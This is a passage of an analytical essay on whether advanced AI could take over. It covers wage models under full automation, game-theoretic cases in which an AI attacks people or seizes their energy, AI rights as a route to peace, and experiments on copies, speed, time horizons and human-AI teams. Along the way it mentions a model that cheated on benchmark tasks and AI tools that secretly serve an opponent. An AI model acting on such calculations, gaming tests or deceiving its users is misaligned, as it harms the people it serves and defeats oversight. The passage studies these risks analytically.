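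Smith's critics reply that computing power will become extremely cheap. He answers that a society with abundant AI would be very rich and would keep finding valuable uses for it, so the cost of using it on a minor task would keep rising. This may be too optimistic. The price of a given amount of computation reflects the value of its other uses, and that price has fallen for decades even though demand has soared. If it keeps falling relative to other prices, so will the most that people can earn from any task that AI can also do.

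Smith agrees that energy would be a serious problem if it became the main limit on AI. He compares this to India in the late 1800s, where using local resources to grow cash crops for sale to richer people far away is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions. When he reposted his essay in 2026, he described it as an argument for laws that stop data centres from using up the land and energy people need.

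Optimists also appeal to history. Machines have taken over most of the tasks that people did in 1800, but workers still receive more than half of national income. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts their share in the United States at around 60% for over a century. Automation made goods cheaper, people spent the savings on other things, and producing those things required workers. Less-skilled workers also came to compete with hundreds of millions of more skilled people, and their incomes still rose. But employers could never get enough skilled people to fill every job, whereas with enough chips they could fill every job with copies of an AI.

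People also differ from horses in that they can own things. Someone who owned a fiftieth of the AI in the example would receive 20 units of code an hour without working, enough to pay for their energy even when energy is scarce. Smith assumes throughout that people own the AI and receive its profits. On that assumption, low wages are a problem of distribution, which taxes and welfare payments could solve.

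### Models of full automation

Several economists have modeled when wages would rise and when they would collapse. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into small tasks that require different amounts of computation. Machines can do every task that requires less than a certain amount, and that amount grows exponentially. The tasks are weak links, as in Jones and Tonetti's model.

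The model has two phases. While enough tasks remain that only people can do, labour is scarce and earns more than capital (machines and computers). When few such tasks remain, some people have to do work that machines can also do, and a worker earns no more than a machine that does the same job. With equal amounts of capital and labour, the second phase begins when machines can do half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital as labour, it begins at 91%. In one version of the model with this higher ratio, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks and then fall by about 85%. Rising wages during early automation are therefore poor evidence that wages will keep rising.

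Wages can rise forever if human tasks have no maximum difficulty and enough very hard ones remain. If there is a maximum, full automation eventually arrives and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation after 20 years and after 5, and find that the economy grows about ten times as fast as under business as usual while wages collapse. In another simulation, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages fall at first, then recover as investment catches up. Korinek's later summary, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), describes this as a race between automation and investment, in which wages can fall even if full automation never comes.

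Two extensions of the model are relevant to the dispute between Barnett and Smith. The first makes production depend on something that nobody can make more of, such as minerals, and as a result growth stalls and wages do worse. The second reserves some jobs for people, such as judge and priest, and if there are enough of them, wages can keep growing even after machines are able to do everything. A wage "collapse" in this model means only that a worker earns what an equivalent machine earns. The basic model leaves out the cost of keeping a worker alive, so it cannot show whether people could live on that wage.

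The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar result in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computers can eventually do all economically valuable work and that computing power keeps expanding. AI then takes over all the work that growth depends on, though people may keep some of the rest. Wages approach the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. In the example, that is 10 units of code for an hour of care, the same as the maximum price. Wages stay above zero in Restrepo's model, but workers' share of total income falls to zero because the rest of the economy keeps growing.

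*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds a distinction between mental and physical work. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that walking and seeing, which people find easy, are very hard to build into machines. If people continued to do some physical tasks for this reason, labour could keep a share of income even with unlimited computing power. The paper leaves measuring the extra cost of automating physical work to future research, so the result is only a possibility for now.

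### When trade pays better than seizure

These models assume that everyone keeps what they own and that nobody trades under threat. Investments in AI companies, for instance, are useful only as long as courts and police uphold the owners' claims. Neither Ricardo's result nor the wage models can show that a powerful AI would respect those claims, because both assume it would.

In the code and care example, whether the AI does better by trading or by seizing energy depends on how much the energy is worth to it and how much it would lose in a conflict. Suppose that energy is scarce and that people own the energy they live on. For each hour a person works, trade at a price of 5 saves the AI 5 units of code. Taking the person's energy would give it 20 units but end the trade, for a net gain of 15. The AI comes out ahead by seizing the energy unless it would lose more in the conflict than the total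 of those hourly gains. If chips are scarce instead and energy is worth only 2 units, the AI would lose 3 units an hour by taking it, even if the person could not resist.

Instead of killing people or trading with them, however, an AI might be able to force them to provide care in return for bare subsistence. It would still benefit from their work and would pay less for it than if it traded with them. Being useful therefore protects people's lives better than it protects their freedom.

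In the 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky responds to the claim that superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that enclosed the Sun to collect its energy would lose almost nothing by leaving a gap. Yudkowsky replies that the same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and that Arnault will not send $77 to anyone who asks.

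He also does not think that people could pay for the light, because they would have to produce more with it, by the AI's standards, than the AI could produce itself. He accepts Ricardo's arithmetic but points out that it assumes both parties will continue to exist. He notes that European settlers did not always gain more from trading with Native Americans than from taking their land.

Yudkowsky's argument assumes an AI that can enclose the Sun and has nothing to fear from people, so it leaves out what an AI might lose in a conflict. This is a strong argument against relying on trade with an AI that has already won, but it doesn't help much in predicting what an AI would do if it might lose. The argument also depends on the AI being completely indifferent to people. If sparing Earth would take so little of the AI's resources, even slight concern for people would be enough reason to do it,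 and Yudkowsky himself says that the outcome depends on what the AI wants and hardly at all on its wealth. He calculates that 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth, would keep every human body running.

### Rights for AI as a reason for peace

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein study AI systems that do have something to fear. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from current law, under which an AI is the property of a company that may delete or retrain it at any time. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's would expect this and would have reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the situation with these payoffs:

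| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Peace would be better for both sides than war, but each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A treaty would not help, because after a successful attack no court would remain to punish the winner.

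Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then exchange a vaccine design for computing time, for example, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

This calculation gives distant exchanges the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more exchanges were necessary. But if each exchange has a 0.1% chance of being the last, the expected total from all exchanges is only 3,000, and an attack is worth more than that however patient the two sides are. With their figures, trade is worth more than an attack only if that chance is below 0.06%. An AI that expected a newer model to replace it soon,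 or expected to outgrow its need for people, might well think the chance was higher.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trust is a further difficulty. Even when trade is worth more than victory, a side that expects an attack should attack first. If peaceful trade is worth 5,001, each side should keep the peace only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the other will, but if trade is worth 10,000, 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein expect the real gains to be enormous, and think that granting rights would itself signal that humans intend to cooperate.

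War destroys resources, which gives both sides another reason to compromise. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. Even an AI with a 95% chance of winning would have a reason to settle, because it could expect 76% from war and would do better under any deal that left people less than 24%. But an AI that was certain to win and would destroy only 0.1% of resources would have almost no reason to settle, since it would gain nothing by leaving people more than 0.1%. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people might make conquest less attractive with a system that destroyed resources valuable to the AI if people lost the war.

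They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace among people. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review of research on trade and conflict found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as finding the opposite. This evidence supports the general idea, but both sides were always people, who need much the same things to live, cannot copy themselves, and could not have replaced the other side's workers within a few days.

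The obvious objection to the proposal is that an AI could use its income to become strong enough to attack. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so rights can at worst delay the conflict. They concede that a delayed conflict could be worse if the AI had meanwhile grown too strong to need peace. They would therefore attach legal duties to these rights and would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private. Their reply depends on the assumption that an AI without rights would attack. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a later game-theoretic analysis, accepts this assumption. But the model has only two players, humanity and AI, and an AI that expected other AI systems to side with people would have much less reason to start a war.

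The proposal also conflicts with Smith's case for optimism, which relies on people owning the AI and receiving its profits. He worries that AI might come to own itself. Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, AI systems would keep some of those profits and could use them to bid against people for land and energy. So the proposal might make an attack less likely and still leave people poorer.

### Bargaining power when work is no longer needed

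People could also lose their influence without any attack, if nobody needed their work. If a carer goes on strike in the code and care example, the AI loses at most 9 units of code an hour, less than 1% of its output, because it gives up 10 units to provide the care itself but saves a wage of at least 1. If only people could provide care and the AI could not run without it, a strike by all carers would stop all 1,000 units. Workers have power when their work is a bottleneck, and better AI removes bottlenecks whether or not any AI system seeks power.

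Kulveit and colleagues apply this idea to whole societies, arguing that economies and governments have served people fairly well largely because they needed people to function. Consumers have money to spend mainly because employers need their labour. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given even autocratic rulers a reason to educate their people and keep some popular support. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and reliant on AI for its administration and defence would have much less reason to do so.

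This can happen without any single decision causing it. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster. Young people may stop learning skills that AI seems likely to take over, which makes AI harder to do without. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of those profits lobbying against rules that would slow them down. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its owner wants would not be enough to keep people from losing influence, because the pressure comes from competition among the owners.

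Human disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people remain rich, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food and energy because AI-run businesses can pay more for land and energy, as in the example of the carer who cannot afford to live. Relative disempowerment could become absolute, because people would rely on others to continue payments that they could no longer demand.

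Existing societies offer mixed evidence on how quickly people lose influence when the economy depends less on their work. Pensioners do little paid work but have great political influence in many democracies, because their votes count as much as anyone's. Many governments that depend on oil revenue are autocratic, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So political rights can last long after the economic reasons for them have weakened. These are comparatively easy cases, because the police, soldiers and officials who uphold these rights are people, who can refuse orders.

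*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving before it could do most physical work, for example, people would keep much of their bargaining power. If it kept improving, they would have the most power to demand shares in AI companies or a constitutional right to an income while strikes could still do serious damage. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages are also rising during this period, so such demands may not seem urgent until it is too late to enforce them.

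## Experiments on speed, copies and long unattended work

Economic models rely on assumptions about how large AI's advantages are, but experiments can measure them, at least on small tasks. Researchers have tested what extra copies of a model add, how quickly models finish work and how long a task they can complete without help.

### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same problem and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

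1 − (1 − p)^k

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains that benchmarks calculate the chance of at least one success in several attempts for each problem, then average over the problems. The result depends on how a model's successes are spread across problems. Suppose a model solves 10% of problems on the first try. If it has a 10% chance on every problem, ten attempts solve 65% of them and fifty solve 99.5%. If it always solves one problem in ten and can never solve the others, it stays at 10% however many copies try.

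Real models fall between these extremes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes a test of a GPT-5 agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task step by step) on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. More attempts would help mainly with the remaining tasks, where it succeeded only some of the time.

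A right answer is also of little use unless someone can identify it. A computer can test a program or check a formal proof automatically. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that where no such check exists, the copies' answers have to be combined in some way, such as by majority vote. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 attempts to 16 raised the share of hard problems with a right answer among the candidates from 60% to 69%, but the share for which the system selected a right answer stayed at 38%. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves more generally that making a good answer more likely to appear through extra attempts doesn't make it easier to recognise.

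Imperfect checks also limit the gains from repeated attempts. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), the share of problems with at least one right answer keeps growing with the number of attempts in mathematics, code and formal proofs, roughly as a power law. The share solved by voting among the answers levels off well below that. If software tests pass some wrong programs, more attempts also produce more wrong programs that pass, and the best number of attempts is often small.

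An AI could reliably check whether it had succeeded at some steps in a takeover. It would know when it had broken into a computer, for example, but it may not find out for months whether an official believed its lie. Failed attempts can also alert the target. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and each failure has a 20% chance of ending the campaign, the AI eventually succeeds only 36% of the time, even with unlimited copies.

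### How many opinions a thousand copies are worth

Voting works well when voters make different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

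A standard formula converts this kind of correlation into an effective number of independent judgments. Suppose n copies each estimate some quantity, their errors have variance σ², and the correlation between any two copies' errors is r. The error of their average then has variance

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

The second term shrinks as copies are added, but the first never does, because it comes from errors that all the copies share. The average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m, so the n copies are worth

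m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. However many copies there are, m cannot exceed 1/r.

| Copies | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| 300 million | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

With a correlation of 0.3 between copies, a thousand copies are equivalent to about 3.3 independent judges, and so are the 300 million copies in Karnofsky's calculation.

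*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured r for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models worth 2.18 independent votes. The panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model. Nine independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel. Human annotators' errors were less correlated than the models'. Some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most people rejected, so the correlation could be lower on questions with firmer answers.

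*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar result on questions with more clear-cut answers. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 91% of the time. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and the paper takes this as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. That seems too generous, because if each question has four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

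These studies compared different models, and copies of one model probably have even more in common. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) tested AI checkers that judge other models' answers. One call to a checker reached 71.9% accuracy (averaged over right and wrong answers), and five calls to the same checker reached 72.2%. Seven checkers chosen for their low correlation reached 80.7%. But they gave a verdict on only 55% of cases, compared with 90% for the repeated calls, so some of their advantage may come from skipping difficult cases.

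The formula applies when copies give opinions on the same question, but not when they divide up the work. A thousand copies that each read a different report have read a thousand reports, however similar their mistakes. Most of the work in Karnofsky's scenario, such as earning money and doing research, can be divided. The copies would be much weaker at judging whether a plan was sound, because a thousand of them could all overlook the same flaw. People who use AI for defence face the same problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate weaker models, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would also have given.

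### Teams of agents

Dividing work among agents adds overhead, because they have to tell one another what they are doing. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured this overhead in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with teams of up to four. Depending on the team's design, agents worked separately, debated as equals, took orders from a coordinator, or had both a coordinator and direct contact with one another. Each team had the same tools and the same limit on total computation as the single agent.

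| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Teams did about as well as single agents (−0.3%) on average across all tasks and team designs. Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could read the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on earlier ones. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients into place and made the item. Teams assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory, and used up their budget on messages.

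Teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to match its performance, with separate agents needing the fewest and hybrid teams the most. Adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could succeed more than about 45% of the time. As models improve, single agents will pass that mark on more tasks, so the argument for using teams will depend on harder tasks.

Because the budget was fixed, the experiment fairly tests how agents are organised, but it doesn't test well the effect of adding more of them. A real group of copies would bring additional computing power, and four agents with a full budget each might well have beaten one. The experiment also can't show how thousands of agents would perform, and its results for software and command-line work come from only 20 tasks each.

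A later preregistered study, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), tested teams on tasks that involve a user. It concludes that the burden of proof for such work lies with anyone who proposes a team. An AI takeover would need both work that is easy to divide, such as searching for weaknesses in thousands of computer systems, and work closer to the Minecraft tasks, such as carrying out a political plot in which each move depends on how people reacted to the last.

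### Speed

Measured differences in speed between AI and people are far smaller than the ten-million-fold gap between computer components and neurons. METR describes agents as "typically several times faster than humans" on the tasks they complete. It gives no exact figure because the time depends heavily on who hosts the model and what software surrounds it. Agents are faster largely because they take fewer steps, often writing a program in one go and looking up less.

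This comparison leaves out failures. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, but each attempt has an even chance of success and an automatic test catches the failures, the agent needs two attempts on average and is only 2.5 times as fast. The human times come from skilled contractors who were new to the material. Someone who already knew the project would finish sooner, and the agent's lead would be smaller.

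Newer models are faster than older ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation of computer tasks in which the new model took about 40 minutes per task and its predecessor about 75, and the new model also scored higher. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and tried to make a program for training AI models run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Neither test included people working without AI, so the results don't show how far ahead of an unaided person the newer models are.

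Real projects also involve waiting for experiments, deliveries or other people's decisions. METR's tasks are self-contained and involve little waiting, and there seem to be no controlled comparisons of AI and people on work that involves more. By Amdahl's law, if six hours of an eight-hour job are spent waiting, an agent that does the other two hours of work five times as fast as a person finishes the whole job only 1.25 times as fast.

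On present evidence, speed matters most in contests that take place entirely inside computers, and much less when an AI has to wait for a factory to be built or a parliament to vote.

### How long a task AI can complete alone

An AI doesn't tire, but it can still go wrong during a long task. METR measures this with the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025). METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then has an agent try each task several times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, and the agent may finish much sooner than a person would.

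A long task, in this sense, is one that cannot simply be split into separate shorter ones. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Having many copies therefore does not by itself lengthen the time horizon.

The horizon has grown quickly. Kwa and colleagues put it at about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, a leading model of early 2025, and by February 2026 it was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

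The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks that long and had often guessed how long people would need for them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's estimate for it was about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if those runs are left out and over 270 if cheating counts as success. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

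However, equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

An even chance of success is too low for many purposes, and the horizon is much shorter at higher reliability. For Opus 4.6 it was about 12 hours at 50% but only about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. A curve of the type METR uses passes through both points if

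chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/12)^0.6)

where t is the human time in hours. The table compares this curve with a worker who has the same 50% horizon and is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of the task.

| Time a person needs | Curve for Opus 4.6 | Constant risk per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 90% | 98% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% | 93% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% | 10% |
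| 120 hours | 20% | 0.1% |

The last two rows exceed 16 hours, the limit up to which METR considered its measurements reliable at the time. Still, the model's success rate falls more slowly with task length than it would if mistakes accumulated steadily with each hour. The model fails at some short tasks and completes some very long ones, which suggests that its failures come more from gaps in its abilities than from a lack of endurance. Such gaps matter most in a plan with many necessary steps, because failing at one step can ruin the plan.

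### Messier work and active opponents

METR's original tasks state clearly what the agent should do, and a program can score the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. The November 2026 update included tasks that call for more judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

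Other tests of realistic work had similar results. METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities, but on a more open-ended research task the model made poor choices about what to measure and which information to prioritise. METR judged it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

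Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that at 80% reliability, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Part of this gap may come from how the companies choose tasks, since researchers sometimes attempt things that turn out to be impossible. But even with a gap a third as large, a benchmark time horizon of a work week would correspond to about half a day of real work. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap amounts to about a year and a half of progress if ability at real work grows as fast as benchmark scores, but Naam argues that it has been growing much more slowly.

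In almost all of these experiments, nobody was trying to make the AI fail. A software task stays the same while an agent works on it, but a defender who notices an intruder can change passwords, disconnect machines or plant false information. Researchers could measure a defender's effect by giving agents the same long tasks with and without one, and letting some defenders use the same AI model. If the time horizon fell from a week to an hour against defenders who had the model, long unattended work would be a much smaller advantage in a contest for control than on tasks without an opponent.

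## Experiments on humans working with AI

One general objection to takeover arguments is that people can use AI too, as when a defender uses the same AI model as the attacker. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that "human-level" ability keeps rising because people keep getting better tools. An AI that made art by itself in late 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of 2022 with an image generator. The relevant gap in a contest is therefore between AI alone and people with the best AI tools, which may be much smaller than the gap between AI and unaided people.

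In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman make the same comparison with two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and one run entirely by AI. They doubt that the AI-run firm would have much of an advantage, because they expect AI to help more with work that people can check once it is finished, such as software, than with long-term strategy. They also think AI tools could help people defend themselves, for example by making it practical to prove mathematically that far more software is secure.

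Grace lists some advantages that an independent AI might keep. Some abilities may not be available as tools. An AI given the final goal can fit every step to it, while a tool is given only its own part. Passing work between a person and a tool also takes time, which matters most in short tasks. If an AI can respond to a computer intrusion in one minute and a person needs nine more to approve the response, the person and AI together take ten times as long as the AI alone, but the same nine minutes would hardly matter in a year-long project.

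The argument is weakest where people have nothing to contribute. Their side is at best as strong as its AI tools, and weaker whenever they overrule good advice or slow the tools down. They could avoid these losses by leaving every decision to the AI, but then their safety would depend entirely on whether the AI was trustworthy. If the tools secretly worked for the other side, using them would make people easier to defeat. Many experiments have measured what people contribute, but few have involved tools that try to mislead them.

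### Improvement and synergy

Suppose a person answers 60% of questions correctly, an AI answers 90%, and the two together answer 80%. The pair scores 20 points higher than the person alone, which researchers call augmentation, but 10 points lower than the AI alone. Synergy requires the pair to outperform both, so a study that never tests the AI alone can show augmentation but not synergy.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and yielded 370 effect sizes, each comparing the pair with either the person or the AI alone. The paper reports these as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average results divided by their standard deviation.

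People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people without it. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the person and AI together scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever of them did better alone in that experiment, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07. On average, AI helped people, but leaving the work to the stronger party would have produced better results. Comparing the pair with the stronger party is a demanding standard, since an employer may not know in advance which one is stronger.

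| Experiments | Pair compared with the better party alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |

In decision tasks, people choose from a fixed set of options, as when diagnosing a disease from a scan. In creation tasks, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, so the gain in those tasks is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often requires a little inspiration from people and a lot of routine production, which AI does well.

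The last two rows of the table matter most for a contest with AI. Pairs did better than either member alone when the person was stronger, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. As AI improves, it becomes stronger at more tasks, so if the pattern holds, people will improve fewer decisions.

### Knowing when to trust the AI

One set of experiments in the meta-analysis suggests why the stronger party matters so much. Participants saw an AI's answer and then gave their own. The researchers kept the design and the AI's accuracy the same across several tasks. Participants were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews but better than it at identifying birds in photographs.

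In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the meta-analysis, the person made the final choice. Such a person can beat the AI only by knowing when it is wrong. If the AI is right with probability a and the person with probability h, and their errors are independent, then among the disagreements in which one of them is right, the AI is right in a share

a(1 − h) / (a(1 − h) + h(1 − a))

A person who always sides with the AI is right exactly this often, so people must be right more often than this to improve on the AI alone. The last two rows of the following table come from this calculation, based on the assumption that people keep any answer on which they and the AI agree.

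| | Fake reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| Person with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Disagreements in which the person chose the right side | 60% | 86% |
| Share needed to match the better party | 69% | 61% |

With the fake reviews, the person, the AI or both would have been right about 88% of the time, so someone who always knew which to trust when they disagreed could have done far better than the AI alone. The participants were too poor at making that choice to gain anything. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are bad at a task are generally also bad at deciding when to trust an AI that does it.

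Better AI makes this judgement harder to get right and less valuable. To do better than an AI that is right 95% of the time, a person who is right 70% of the time has to choose the right side in more than 89% of their disagreements. If the AI improves to 99%, the person has to choose correctly in about 98% of disagreements, and even perfect judgement would raise the pair's accuracy only to 99.7%.

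Some people accept AI advice without looking for further information, and others ignore it because they dislike or distrust automation. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on the causes of both errors. People often misjudge their own ability relative to the AI's, or start to copy the AI even when it is wrong. A mistaken explanation from the AI can mislead them further. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to synergy.

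### Results with generative AI

Most of the AI systems in that meta-analysis were simple predictive models, far less capable than today's language models. Results showed some sign of improvement by the end of the period. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall gain or loss.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a larger analysis of newer systems, again found losses. It used AI agents to search for experiments with generative AI and extract the results. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people without it, but 0.35 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone. The 95% interval for the loss, from −0.52 to −0.18, overlaps with the earlier analysis's interval, so synergy may not have become rarer, but it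 has clearly not become normal.

The synergy estimate is the less reliable of the two. Only 171 of the effect sizes, about 9%, come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and results varied widely between experiments. The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take months or years to appear, so even this analysis provides little evidence about the leading models of late 2026. Those models are stronger than the ones in the experiments. If the pattern in the 2024 results holds, that should make synergy in decisions rarer, unless people also get better at working with them.

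### Doctors and diagnostic AI

Medicine is a good test of the equipped-humans argument because doctors are highly trained and carry responsibility for their decisions. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and coordinates several AI agents acting as a panel of doctors. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

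*Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) reports that the physicians could use textbooks and the internet. But none of the reported results come from doctors who used Microsoft's system, so the study compares AI with people using older tools. It doesn't show whether a doctor would have raised or lowered the system's 83% score. *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (Fox News, 2026) adds that the physicians were not specialists working together, as might happen with cases this difficult.

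A comparison between AI and people can depend heavily on what the people are allowed to use. In an earlier version of the study, Nori, Daswani and colleagues' *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the system diagnosed 85% of the journal's cases and 21 doctors averaged about 20%. Those doctors had no search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. Reference materials probably explain much of the rise to 36% in the later version, though the two groups of doctors may also have differed.

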